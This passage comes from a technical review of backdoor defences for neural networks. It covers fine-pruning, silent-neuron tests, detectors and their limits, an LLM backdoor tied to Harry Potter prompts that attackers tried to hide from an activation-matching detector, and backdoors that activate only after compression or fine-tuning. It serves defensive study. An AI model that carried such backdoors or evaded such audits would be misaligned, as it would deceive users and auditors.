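| Everyday objects | Adap-Patch | no correct alarms | 79.3 | 92.9 |
| German traffic signs | Adap-Blend | 1.9 | 95.4 | 96.7 |
| German traffic signs | Adap-Patch | 50.8 | 60.1 | 98.0 |

The scores imply that TED found about 57% of the triggered images in the first attack in the table, and TED-LaST about 93%. Mo and colleagues also devised attacks that combine more of the known ways of disguising a trigger. TED-LaST's lowest score against these attacks was 85.6, and TED scored 58.7 on the same attack.

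This is a clear improvement, but the false alarms would be a problem in practice. The detector's threshold is set to flag about 5% of clean inputs. The main tests used equal numbers of clean and triggered images, which makes that rate look harmless. If one input in a thousand had the trigger, 100,000 inputs would produce about 93 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones.

None of the "adaptive" attacks in these tests was tuned against TED-LaST itself. They combine known ways of altering training data, most of which researchers developed to get past earlier detectors. In the experiments, TED-LaST handled attacks that weaken its predecessor, TED, but TED had also performed well against the attacks of its time. An attacker who controlled the training could target the positions that TED-LaST measures, and Mo and colleagues did not test that.

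Such differences disappear when a survey only counts how many papers consider an adaptive attacker. In the review by Abad and colleagues, about 67% of defences from security conferences and 55% of those from AI conferences did so, but the reviewers warn that testing against an adaptive attacker is not enough by itself to show that a defence works. Only 9 of the 183 papers measured how well hidden their attacks were. Some activation checks also fail when the attacker does not adapt. In the reviewers' own experiments, one long-established method removed training images whose internal activations stood out, but average attack success was still 95.3% on a dataset with 100 classes when a fifth of the training images carried a trigger.

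An attack aimed at the defence itself appears in Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. Their detector is for language models and needs a trusted public model for comparison, though not necessarily the one from which the suspect was made. They train the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about ten thousand ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The detector then scores new prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ:

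score(x) = sum over layers of ‖activations of the trained reference model − activations of the suspect‖

Prompts related in meaning to the trigger also score high, which helps a defender who does not know what to look for. One test backdoor responded to people expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of everyday prompts, the group about Harry Potter scored highest, although none of its prompts contained the trigger.

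Haselhorst and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knows the method by training the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. In six versions of this attack, the backdoor worked on 13% to 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal this way without sacrificing the backdoor.

That conclusion is somewhat too strong for the numbers. In the version that kept 48% attack success, the Harry Potter group dropped from 1st to 31st place. An auditor who read only the ten highest-scoring groups, the cutoff the researchers themselves use, would have missed it. A backdoor that works about half the time is still dangerous if the attacker can try again. In another version, with 43% attack success, the group came 9th, so the auditor would have found it. The defence clearly hindered the attacker, but some versions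 of the attack went undetected and still worked fairly often.

All six versions used the same backdoor, in a model with about seven billion parameters, and Haselhorst and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary. They also expect the method to be much weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters. Such a trigger has no related prompts that would reveal it, and the defender is unlikely to type the string by chance.

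## Why fine-tuning is added to pruning, and where it fails

The pruning-aware attack defeats pruning because it puts the backdoor in neurons that the network needs for clean inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second step, fine-tuning, in which the defender trains the network a little further on clean data. This takes more skill and computing than pruning but far less than training a new network. Their fine-tuning runs on AlexNet, the network they used for speech, finished within an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days.

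A defender who can fine-tune still needs to prune, because fine-tuning has almost no effect on neurons that stay inactive on clean data.

### Why fine-tuning skips silent neurons

Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much the network's error would change if that weight changed slightly. Take a neuron with incoming weights w, a bias b and one outgoing weight v. Its total is z = w·x + b, and its activation is a = ReLU(z). Let δ be the rate at which the error changes with the total that v feeds into. For a single input, the gradients are

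gradient for v = δ × a

gradient for w = δ × v × ReLU′(z) × x

gradient for b = δ × v × ReLU′(z)

Here ReLU′(z) is the slope of ReLU, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. If the neuron is silent because z is negative, a is zero, so the gradient for v is zero. The slope is also zero, so the gradients for w and b are zero. Fine-tuning averages these gradients over the clean inputs, so the average is zero if the neuron is silent on all of them. In the original toy network, the total inside h3 is −0.5 on every clean input, so fine-tuning leaves its incoming weight, its bias and its outgoing weight of 4 unchanged.

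*Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) reaches the same result by following paths through the network. The gradient for a weight is a sum over all the paths that run through it, and a path with an inactive neuron adds nothing to the sum. A weight attached to an inactive neuron lies only on such paths, so its gradient is zero. Other weights on the backdoor path may also lie on active paths, so fine-tuning can still weaken a backdoor indirectly.

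The argument holds only while the neuron stays completely silent. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) notes that with other activation functions, the gradients may be very small instead of zero. A silent neuron in a deep network can also become active again if training changes earlier layers. The survey *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reports that ReLU neurons often fall silent during training but rarely stay silent throughout. Fine-tuning is short and takes small steps, so it probably reactivates fewer of them than full training does.

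Weight decay is another exception. This common training option shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, worked out the effect on a silent neuron in a two-layer ReLU network:

strength at time t = e^(−2λt) × strength at the start

The strength is the size of the outgoing weight times the combined size of the incoming weights and bias, and λ is the decay rate. The incoming weights and bias shrink in proportion, so the neuron still responds to the same inputs, but more weakly. In the toy network, h3 would weaken slowly, while training on clean data would counteract the shrinking of h1 and h2. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay rate of 0.0005, both ordinary choices, 2,000 training steps would reduce what h3 adds to the score for B only from 2 to about 1.96.

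Some weight penalties can make a silent neuron fire again, not just shrink its weights. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) describes one that pushes the weight vectors in a layer towards right angles with each other, which can rotate a silent neuron's incoming weights until the neuron fires. Plain fine-tuning does not include such a penalty.

### How the two steps cover for each other

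Pruning removes the silent neurons that fine-tuning leaves unchanged. Fine-tuning can change the active neurons that pruning has to keep, and it also restores some of the clean accuracy that pruning costs. Liu and colleagues compared the combination, fine-pruning, with fine-tuning alone, against both the ordinary backdoors and the pruning-aware ones:

| Network | Attack | Attack success with no defence | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning |
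|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Face | pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | pruning-aware | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and in the sign detector with the ordinary backdoor it raised accuracy from 84.9% to 87.3%. The attack on traffic signs still succeeded about a third of the time, though some of those successes may again be ordinary mistakes caused by the sticker.

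The ordinary attack on traffic signs fits the gradient argument best, since fine-tuning alone hardly affected it. The result for the face recogniser fits less well, because fine-tuning alone completely removed the ordinary backdoor even though it used dormant neurons. Fine-tuning may have changed other weights on the backdoor path, but Liu and colleagues do not explain the result.

It is also unclear why fine-tuning alone left the pruning-aware attack on speech with a 52% success rate. The attack's neurons were active on clean data, so fine-tuning should have been able to change them. Pruning before fine-tuning reduced the success rate to zero, which is surprising if pruning removed only decoys. Perhaps it also removed some of the shared neurons, and fine-tuning then repaired the damage. Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning works equally well with or without pruning against the pruning-aware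 attack, but their speech results clearly contradict this.

### Is fine-pruning always the better choice?

To compare the defences, Liu and colleagues gave the defender a score, or utility, equal to clean accuracy minus attack success. The attacker's score is the same number with the opposite sign. For the speech recogniser, the defender's scores are:

| Defence | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
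|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555 | 0.988 − 0.520 = 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.988 − 0.020 = 0.968 | 0.986 − 0.000 = 0.986 |

Fine-pruning scores higher against both attacks, so the defender should choose it even without knowing which attack to expect. If the attacker anticipates this and picks the ordinary attack, the defender still scores 0.968. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-pruning is always the best strategy.

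Their other results nearly support this. On traffic signs, fine-pruning scores 0.585 against the ordinary attack and 0.508 against the pruning-aware one, while fine-tuning scores −0.064 and 0.453. On faces, both defences score 0.978 against the ordinary attack, but fine-tuning scores 0.978 against the pruning-aware attack and fine-pruning scores 0.977. "Always" is therefore not quite true, though the difference is too small to matter. Liu and colleagues also say that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should use the ordinary attack. This holds for traffic signs but not for speech, where the pruning-aware attack leaves the defender with the lower score.

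A bigger limitation is that the table applies only to models with a backdoor. On a clean model, only a defence's effect on accuracy matters. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured this effect on image classifiers whose training data contained at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a working backdoor. The result depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. When it had fallen during training, as it normally does, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.13 percentage points and fine-pruning by 1.05. When it had stayed constant, the classifiers were less accurate to begin with, and both defences raised their accuracy by roughly two points. The loss also depends on how much clean data the defender has. In separate runs, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it.

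We can roughly estimate when fine-pruning is better than fine-tuning by combining the losses for normally trained classifiers with the speech scores, although these come from different networks. Against the ordinary attack, fine-pruning gains 0.413 over fine-tuning if the model has a backdoor and loses about 0.009 if it doesn't. Fine-pruning is therefore better only if more than about 2% of the models the defender receives have backdoors. This threshold is lower for a defender who considers a successful attack much worse than an ordinary mistake.

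### An active neuron with a weight that never changes

Liu and colleagues expected fine-tuning to work on shared neurons because clean inputs activate them. The modified toy network shows a gap in this reasoning. Its backdoor neuron is h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1 + 3·x3), with an outgoing weight of 1. On the clean input (0.2, 0.8, 0), the total is 0.6, so the neuron is active and its slope is 1. The gradients for its incoming weights are

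x1: δ × 0.2

x2: δ × 0.8

x3: δ × 0

Fine-tuning can change the weights on x1 and x2, but the weight on x3 stays at 3 because x3 is 0 on every clean input. Fine-pruning therefore removes the two dead neurons, h3 and h4, adjusts the rest of the network slightly, and leaves the backdoor working. Only a large change elsewhere, such as a much more negative bias in h2, would stop it, and nothing in the clean data would cause one. Although h2 is active on clean inputs, the part of it that carries the trigger's effect is not, and fine-tuning misses any such part of a network.

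This example is extreme because x3 exists only for the trigger. In a photograph, the pixels that a sticker would cover have values in clean images too. A convolutional layer applies the same filter across the whole image, and later neurons combine many features. A weight that helps carry the trigger's effect will therefore usually receive some non-zero inputs from clean images, so fine-tuning will update it. But those updates are made to improve accuracy on clean data, and they weaken the backdoor only as a side effect.

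How much the features of triggered and clean images overlap may depend on whether the attacker trained the model from scratch or started from a pretrained one. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, plotted the internal features of two classifiers with the same kind of backdoor. In the classifier trained from scratch, triggered and clean images were highly entangled. In the one that started from a pretrained model, the triggered images formed a fairly separate cluster. The evidence is thin, since these are two-dimensional plots of a single attack, but it suggests that fine-tuning may do less to remove a backdoor added to an existing model.

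Pruning is harder when clean inputs also activate the backdoor neurons. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) reports that fine-pruning failed for this reason after the sunglasses backdoor was retrained with different settings.

### Nearby minima that keep the backdoor

Liu and colleagues did not claim that fine-pruning would stop every attack. Fine-tuning continues training from a starting point that the attacker chose, and moves towards a nearby local minimum, where no small change to the weights further reduces the error on clean data. If the network at that minimum still contains the backdoor, fine-tuning will not remove it. They could not rule out that an attacker might find such a starting point, and suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise must destroy the backdoor, because in the limit the defender is training a new network from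 scratch, but they left open how much is enough.

Several papers describe something close to this problem in networks not designed to resist fine-tuning. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports that backdoored models are often stuck in a "backdoor region" that is hard to leave through plain fine-tuning, even with all the available clean data. *PBP* (2024) found that malware classifiers often returned to the backdoored behaviour during fine-tuning on clean data. *BAN* (2024) also uses noise, but chooses it to increase the network's errors and then trains the network to answer correctly despite it.

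Fine-tuning may bring back part of a backdoor. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024), Lin, Liu and colleagues set selected weights to zero until attack success reached 0% for four backdoors. Plain fine-tuning then raised clean accuracy from 81–83% to about 91%, but it also raised attack success to between 1.7% and 7.6%. The lowest figure is weak evidence of a return, since the nearly clean models in *TARE* had attack success rates of 0.6% to 4.5%. The other three were above 5%, which suggests a small but real return.

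### Fine-pruning in recent tests

Fine-pruning is the third most popular baseline in the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, so it has been tested many times. *TARE* is more neutral than most of those tests because it examines how BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, measures the drawbacks of defences. Xu, Xu and Zhu count a backdoor as removed if attack success is 5% or less. By that standard, fine-pruning removed the *BadNets* backdoor from a classifier of small everyday images in all 11 runs. On four other attacks, including one that blends a faint picture into the whole image, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a related method together succeeded in 1 of 69 runs. Fine-pruning was used in 23 of those runs, so it succeeded at most once.

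The results also depended on how the attacker trained the model. The same three methods removed the *BadNets* backdoor in all 33 runs when the learning rate fell during training, but in only 15 of 33 when it stayed constant. This agrees with the 2020 result on the sunglasses backdoor. Recipients usually cannot tell how a model was trained, so they cannot use this finding to predict whether the methods will work.

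Even the good *BadNets* result is in doubt. Lin and colleagues used the same benchmark, dataset and type of network, but found that fine-pruning left an attack success rate of 57.1%, against 1.5% for fine-tuning alone. Averaged over eight attacks, fine-pruning left 54.7% and fine-tuning 34.8%. On a harder dataset with seven attacks, the averages were 65.1% and 40.9%. Fine-pruning did better on some attacks, but these averages contradict the advice always to prefer it. The two papers may have used different versions or settings of the defence, but the conflict remains unexplained.

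The 288-case benchmark of image classifiers gave better results, with median attack success between 6% and 30% after pruning and fine-tuning. In other settings, the combination has mostly done badly:

- On object detectors, Dunnett and colleagues tried pruning, fine-tuning, both together and a stronger form of fine-tuning. The best of the four still left median attack success of 94.5% on everyday photographs and 65.3% on traffic signs.
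- On models for tables of data, *CatBack* (2025) reports that fine-pruning removed the backdoor in one type of network on small tasks with two classes. It failed on large datasets, even with 90% of the neurons pruned.
- On text classifiers, *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) tested a trigger based on sentence structure. Attack success was 41.7% after fine-tuning alone and 31.7% with a method that prunes by gradients instead of dormancy.
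- *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) presents an image backdoor that survived until fine-pruning had removed nearly all of a layer's 512 filters, by which point clean accuracy had collapsed too.

Most of these tests measure the attack's success only with the attacker's original trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), two defences based on fine-tuning reduced that trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%, but other triggers still worked on 63% to 87% of images. A low success rate for the original trigger therefore does not prove that the backdoor is gone.

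## What silence on clean data can and cannot prove

A defender can try to repair a model by pruning or fine-tuning it without knowing whether it has a backdoor. Often, though, the defender wants to find out whether it has one, and may treat neurons that stay silent on clean data as evidence. Networks without backdoors also contain silent neurons, so this evidence may be a false alarm. Other tests on clean data can miss a backdoor that such data never activates, and no test will find a backdoor that doesn't work yet.

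### Silent neurons in honest networks

The share of silent neurons in an honest network depends heavily on how its developers trained it. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a small image classifier with several optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights during training. They counted a filter as inactive if its activation stayed at practically zero on every training image. The table compares two common optimisers, SGD and Adam, each combined with L2 regularisation, a training penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. Each row gives the most accurate result for that combination:

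| Optimiser | Classes of image | Inactive filters | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 10 | 0% | 10.5% |
| Adam | 10 | 71% | 10.5% |
| SGD | 100 | 0% | 37.4% |
| Adam | 100 | 47% | 36.6% |

The two networks for ten classes were equally accurate, but one had no inactive filters and the other had 71%. A defender who treated inactive filters as a warning sign would have rejected the second network because of its optimiser. The share of inactive filters also depends on the form of the penalty. With weight decay instead of L2 regularisation, the best network trained with Adam for 100 classes had an error of 36.2% and only 3% inactive filters.

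Mehta and colleagues attribute the difference between the optimisers to how the penalty affects selective filters. A filter that responds to only a few images rarely gets an update that improves the network's answers, while the penalty keeps shrinking its weights, so it may eventually stop responding altogether. Adam produced more selective filters than SGD and made the penalty act on them faster. Without the penalty, at most 3% of filters were inactive with either optimiser. Many silent filters in networks without backdoors therefore probably once detected rare features.

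In the last network in the table, the silent filters were concentrated in the later layers. By a closely related measure, 55% of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer were inactive, compared with 9% in the third layer. Liu and colleagues looked for backdoors in the last convolutional layer, so a defender following their method would have found about 280 suspicious filters in a network with no backdoor.

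Other training choices also affect how many neurons fall silent. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* reports that silent filters accumulated early in the training of an image classifier with 3,904 filters, and that few recovered. Higher learning rates, smaller batches of training images and stronger penalties all produced more silent filters. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025), however, found no silent neurons in digit classifiers with 12 to 24 hidden neurons, even after 95% of their weights were removed. Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't know how it was trained, so they can't tell how many silent neurons would be normal for it.

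High rates of inactivity also occur in models that people use. In *CRAFT*, Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023) examined nine popular face-recognition models and found that between 31 and 47 of the 64 filters in the first layer were inactive. They defined inactivity by weights instead of activations, counting a filter as inactive if all its weights were within 0.001 of zero. In a test on training images, setting such weights to exactly zero did not change the model's output. They treated these filters as a missed opportunity and obtained more accurate models by reviving them during training.

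Testing whether a silent neuron would affect the output if activated doesn't separate backdoors from ordinary neurons either. Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, trained a standard image classifier, ResNet34, and found 13 first-layer channels that output zero on every validation image. Adding random activity to all 13 raised the network's loss, a measure of its error, by 1.27. Adding it to one channel at a time raised the loss by 0.024. A version without skip connections, which carry a layer's output past later layers, had two silent channels, and disturbing them had practically no effect.

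Kobayashi and Shouno suspect that skip connections let later layers use the same channels for other features. If so, a channel can be silent in the first layer and still matter in later ones. This is a problem for the defender, who would also expect h3, the backdoor neuron in the original toy network, to be silent on clean data but able to change the output.

Neurons that rarely fire are a different kind of false alarm, because removing them lowers accuracy. In *Network Trimming*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016) measured how often each neuron in VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, output zero across 50,000 validation images. They found 631 neurons that did so more than 90% of the time. Neurons in the last convolutional layer output zero 93% of the time on average. They then removed the neurons with the most zeros from two layers, 24 of 512 in one and 619 of 4,096 in the other. Accuracy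 fell from 68.4% to 64.1%, so the network had been using at least some of those neurons. Retraining then raised accuracy to 71.2%.

A false alarm does little harm if the defender only wants to prune and the neuron is truly dead. If the neuron detects a rare feature, the harm from pruning it may be too small to notice. Removing a neuron that is essential for one clean input in 1,000 lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A defender who accepts a loss of 4 points could therefore remove 40 such neurons, each essential for different inputs. In a traffic-sign detector, the affected inputs might include every example of an uncommon sign.

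### How much a test set can show

Suppose a neuron fires on a random clean input with probability p, and the defender tests n inputs drawn independently. The probability that the neuron stays silent on all of them is

P(silent) = (1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest firing rate that is still compatible with silence, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a neuron stays silent on n inputs, the defender can be 95% confident that its firing rate is at most about 3/n. If the rate were higher, the defender would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no activation. The last column below applies the first formula to a neuron that fires once in 1,000 inputs on average.

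| Clean inputs tested | Upper limit on the firing rate | Chance that the once-in-1,000 neuron stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.61 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.00005 |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | practically 0 |

With 500 inputs, the defender will more often than not mistake this neuron for a silent one. The defender needs about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once.

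The 3/n limit applies to a single neuron that the defender chose before the test. A defender who screens a whole layer for silent neurons needs a higher limit, because some neurons will be silent by luck. For a layer of 512 neurons, a standard correction raises the limit to about 9.2/n, or 1.8% instead of 0.6% for 500 inputs.

Some neurons do fire very rarely in practice. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, ran the language model T5 on 800 texts containing 409,600 tokens (words or word fragments). Every neuron in the layer they examined fired at least occasionally, but the least active fired on only about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four times in the test. By the formula above, a test on 8,192 tokens would miss that neuron about 92% of the time. The real chance of missing it may be higher, because tokens from the same text are related and so provide less information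 than the same number of independent samples. Images have the same problem if many of them are frames from one video.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies networks that break a language model's activations into simpler features. It reports that counts of inactive features from a single batch of data often mark rare features as dead, so its main measure covers at least ten million tokens.

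Testing on different kinds of data can also help separate neurons that detect rare features from neurons that never fire. *Aurora* (2026) did this with a language model and found that 99.7% of the neurons it classed as dead were dead on every dataset tried. A neuron for a rare topic would probably have fired on at least one dataset, so most of these neurons are unlikely to detect rare features.

Testing on more clean data, or more varied clean data, will not separate a dead neuron from a backdoor neuron, because the limit of 3/n applies to inputs like those in the test, and an attacker does not draw the trigger from that population. Even a million clean inputs would not distinguish h3 from h4 in the original toy network. Long silence is also not suspicious in itself. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that in language models trained to use few neurons at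 a time, over 30% of the neurons were silent for more than a million tokens.

A neuron's silence on a modest sample may still be enough to justify removing it if the goal is only a smaller model. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) reports an experiment that, 5% of the way through training, switched off every neuron that was silent on one batch of 8,192 tokens. These made up about 30% of all neurons. The rest of the training went well without them, but performance collapsed when the same share was switched off at random. This shows that the model could learn its normal task without the silent neurons, but not what they would do when a trigger is present.

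### Three propositions about a silent backdoor

A backdoor that clean data never activates also evades many tests that don't examine neurons. In *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who edits the weights of a finished classifier without any training data. The backdoor path has one neuron in each layer before the output, and the path responds to the trigger but almost never to clean inputs.

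To analyse it, they compare the backdoored classifier f with a second classifier h, which is f without the neurons on the backdoor path. Since h has no backdoor, a test that cannot tell f from h cannot detect the backdoor. The three propositions all assume that none of the defender's inputs activates the path:

1. A test that uses only the classifier's outputs on those inputs gives the same verdict for f and h.
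2. A test that uses only the gradients of the output with respect to those inputs gives the same verdict for f and h.
3. Fine-tuning f on those inputs leaves the parameters of the neurons on the path unchanged.

The proofs are short. If the path is silent, it adds nothing to the output, so f(x) = h(x). The path stays silent under a small change to x, so the gradients are equal too. The third proposition follows from the gradient argument in the previous section, with the same exception for weight decay.

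In the original toy network, the gradient of the score for B with respect to x3 is zero on every clean input, because h3 stays silent until x3 exceeds 0.5. A defender who searches for a trigger by following gradients from clean inputs therefore gets no indication that raising x3 would help. Trying x3 = 1 would expose the backdoor, but the propositions don't cover that input because it activates the path. In an image, the defender would have to guess many pixels at once. Cao and colleagues calculate that if 16 trigger pixels took random, independent values, the chance of activating the path could be as low as about 3 in a billion.

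Real pixels are not independent, so they also counted activations on test images. In all ten networks, the path activated on every triggered image. In nine of them, it activated on none of the clean images, in test sets of 10,000 to 50,000. For a test set of 10,000, this limits the activation rate on clean images to about 0.03%. In the tenth network, one clean image in 10,000 activated the path. That is rare, but the propositions require the path to stay silent on all of the defender's inputs. At that rate, a defender who fine-tuned on 60,000 images would expect about six to activate it, and the third proposition would not strictly hold.

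### Is the backdoor "provably undetectable"?

Cao and colleagues call their backdoor "provably undetectable" by several leading defences, but their propositions support this only for defences that use outputs or input gradients. A defender who has the checkpoint can also read the weights and internal activations, which differ between f and h. In f, every layer before the output contains a path neuron that is silent on the defender's data, and the editing leaves unusual zeros in the weights. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could weaken the attack by pruning neurons with small outputs on clean data.

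Reading the activations would not prove that the model has a backdoor, because the path neurons might be a few among hundreds of silent neurons. But the defender could disable the backdoor without identifying them, by removing all the silent neurons in any one of these layers, because every neuron on the path is necessary. The propositions imply that removing the path would not reduce accuracy on the defender's data, since f and h give the same outputs there.

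The comparison with h also leaves out the original classifier that the attacker started from. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in eight of the ten networks, but by 2.6 and 2.7 points in the two trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A user who knows the original's published accuracy might notice the larger drops. The attack succeeded 100% of the time in all ten networks.

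### Results against six defences

Cao and colleagues tested the backdoor against six defences, mainly on handwritten digits and with further tests on small everyday images. They adapted it to two of the defences:

| Defence | How it works | Backdoor tested on digits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | searches for a small pattern that forces one label | silent on clean data | flagged none of 5 backdoored models |
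| MNTD | trains a second classifier to judge models by their outputs | silent on clean data | flagged no backdoored model in either of two network types |
| Fine-tuning | trains further on clean data | silent on clean data | attack success stayed high |
| I-BAU | finds harmful patterns and trains the model to resist them | silent on clean data | attack success stayed at 100% in two networks |
| Lipschitz pruning | removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to changes in their inputs | adapted to this defence | attack success stayed high |
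| Fine-pruning | removes the least active neurons, then fine-tunes | adapted so that clean inputs activate the path | attack success stayed high |

The propositions predict the first three results. For Neural Cleanse and MNTD, the argument from the propositions is stronger evidence than the count of misses, because the samples are very small. By the exact formula above, a method that misses all five models could still have a detection rate as high as 45%.

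On everyday images, I-BAU reduced attack success to 10%, but clean accuracy fell from 80.2% to 18.6%. With ten classes, a model guessing at random would choose the attacker's label 10% of the time, so I-BAU had ruined the model rather than repaired it.

For the fine-pruning test on digits, Cao and colleagues changed the backdoor so that clean inputs also activated its path. The trigger activated the path much more strongly, so the network could still tell the two kinds of input apart. Pruning first removes the neurons that clean data almost never activates, so it missed this path, as it did with the pruning-aware attack of 2018. The experiment therefore does not show whether pruning would miss a silent path. Cao and colleagues also do not specify which version of the backdoor they used when they reported 100% attack success after fine-pruning on everyday images.

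The range of pruning was also narrow. The published curve for digits stops at 28% of the neurons, which would be nine of the 32 in the small network's hidden layer. Liu and colleagues had to remove at least 68% of a layer before their ordinary backdoors failed. Cao and colleagues also tried pruning until clean accuracy had dropped by up to 5% and then fine-tuning, and the adapted backdoor survived that too.

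The adapted backdoor also got past the other five defences in their experiments. But clean inputs activate its path, so it doesn't meet the condition of the propositions. Cao and colleagues describe another variant, designed to evade both a count of zero weights and a search for silent first-layer neurons. On everyday images, its first-layer backdoor neuron was more active on clean data than many other filters, and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. They left this variant out of their main method because it "compromises our theoretical guarantees". Both active versions survived pruning in the tests, but the proofs cover only the silent version, which is vulnerable to pruning.

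Cao and colleagues tried PatchCleanser, a defence that examines inputs during use by covering different parts of an image and comparing the resulting labels. It reduced attack success to the level of random guessing when the trigger was small, but the attack still succeeded every time when the trigger filled about 2% of the image.

### When the tested model is not the deployed one

All the tests so far assume that the defender examines the same model that people will use. But many users change a model after downloading it, for example by compressing it to run faster or fine-tuning it for their own task, and some backdoors begin to work only after such a change. Before the change, even the correct trigger has almost no effect, though the neurons involved may be active on clean data.

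*Silent Until Sparse* (Guo, Brau and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that compression activates. Common hardware and software support the compression method, which sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero and generally keeps the larger ones. This is also called pruning, but it removes small weights instead of inactive neurons. Because the method is predictable, an attacker can prepare a model that behaves normally until the user compresses it. Across ten networks, the two versions of the attack succeeded on average 3.7% and 4.1% of the time before compression and 99.9% afterwards. Accuracy on clean data stayed above 90% in nearly all the networks.

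Guo and colleagues ran three checks on the released models:

- Neural Cleanse did not flag the attacker's label in any of the nine networks tested.
- ABS, which raises neurons' activations artificially and watches the output, did not list that label among its three main suspects in any of the nine.
- Lipschitz pruning left the hidden backdoor in place. When the researchers compressed the models afterwards, attack success was between 96.9% and 100%.

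Fine-tuning the compressed models on clean data did not help either, and attack success stayed at 99.7% or higher.

In *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning activates the backdoor. The attacker releases a general-purpose image model without knowing what data the user will fine-tune it on. In the main tests, on five image collections, attack success was below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% afterwards. It was at least 94% after fine-tuning under every other setting the researchers tried. This is a serious problem for the advice to repair a suspect model by fine-tuning it.

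Li and colleagues tried seven defences, all of which detected the *BadNets* backdoor but none of which detected the backdoor described here. They attribute the failure to the defences' assumption that a backdoor already works before fine-tuning. This leaves open whether the same defences would detect it after fine-tuning.

Neither paper reports a search for dormant neurons. Such a search might happen to flag some of the neurons involved, but its results would apply only to the released model. Compression and fine-tuning change the weights, so a silent neuron may become active, or an active one silent. Guo and colleagues recommend repeating backdoor checks after compression and after any fine-tuning. A public repository that scans each upload once cannot do this for its users, because they may each compress or fine-tune the same model differently.

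## Other ways to find backdoor neurons: paths, distributions and stress tests

A neuron that stays inactive on clean inputs may belong to a backdoor, detect something rare or do nothing, and more clean data won't always show which. Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence. Some methods use data that contains the trigger, or the traces that such data leaves in a model during training. Others need only clean data and disturb the model to find neurons that react unusually.

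### Following the active paths

In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) trace how each input feature affects the output. They assume the defender has the model and a dataset in which some records contain the trigger, but does not know which records or what the trigger is. This fits a developer who trained a model on a poisoned public dataset and kept the data, but usually not someone who downloaded a finished model.

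The method relies on a property of ReLU networks. For any single input, some neurons output zero, so their weights have no effect on the answer and the defender can ignore them. The remaining weights form active paths, which are chains that connect an input feature to the output. Every ReLU on these paths passes its total on unchanged, so for this one input the network is just a weighted sum:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + constant

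The coefficients β vary between inputs because different neurons are active. The contribution of feature j is its coefficient times its value, βⱼxⱼ.

In the original toy network, the triggered input (0.9, 0.2, 1) activates only h1 and h3, and the score for B minus the score for A is −x1 + x2 + 4·x3 − 2. The three inputs contribute −0.9, 0.2 and 4. In the modified toy network, whose backdoor shares h2 with normal behaviour, they contribute −1.8, 0.4 and 3. The third input makes the largest contribution in both networks, so the method does not depend on the backdoor neuron being dormant.

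Høyheim and colleagues calculate the contributions for every record and group records with similar contributions. They treat the largest group as normal and compare each other group with it, one feature at a time:

difference = (average contribution in the group − average contribution in the largest group)²

An analyst then examines the features that differ most, looking for signs such as a single value that appears in every record of the group, and makes the final judgement.

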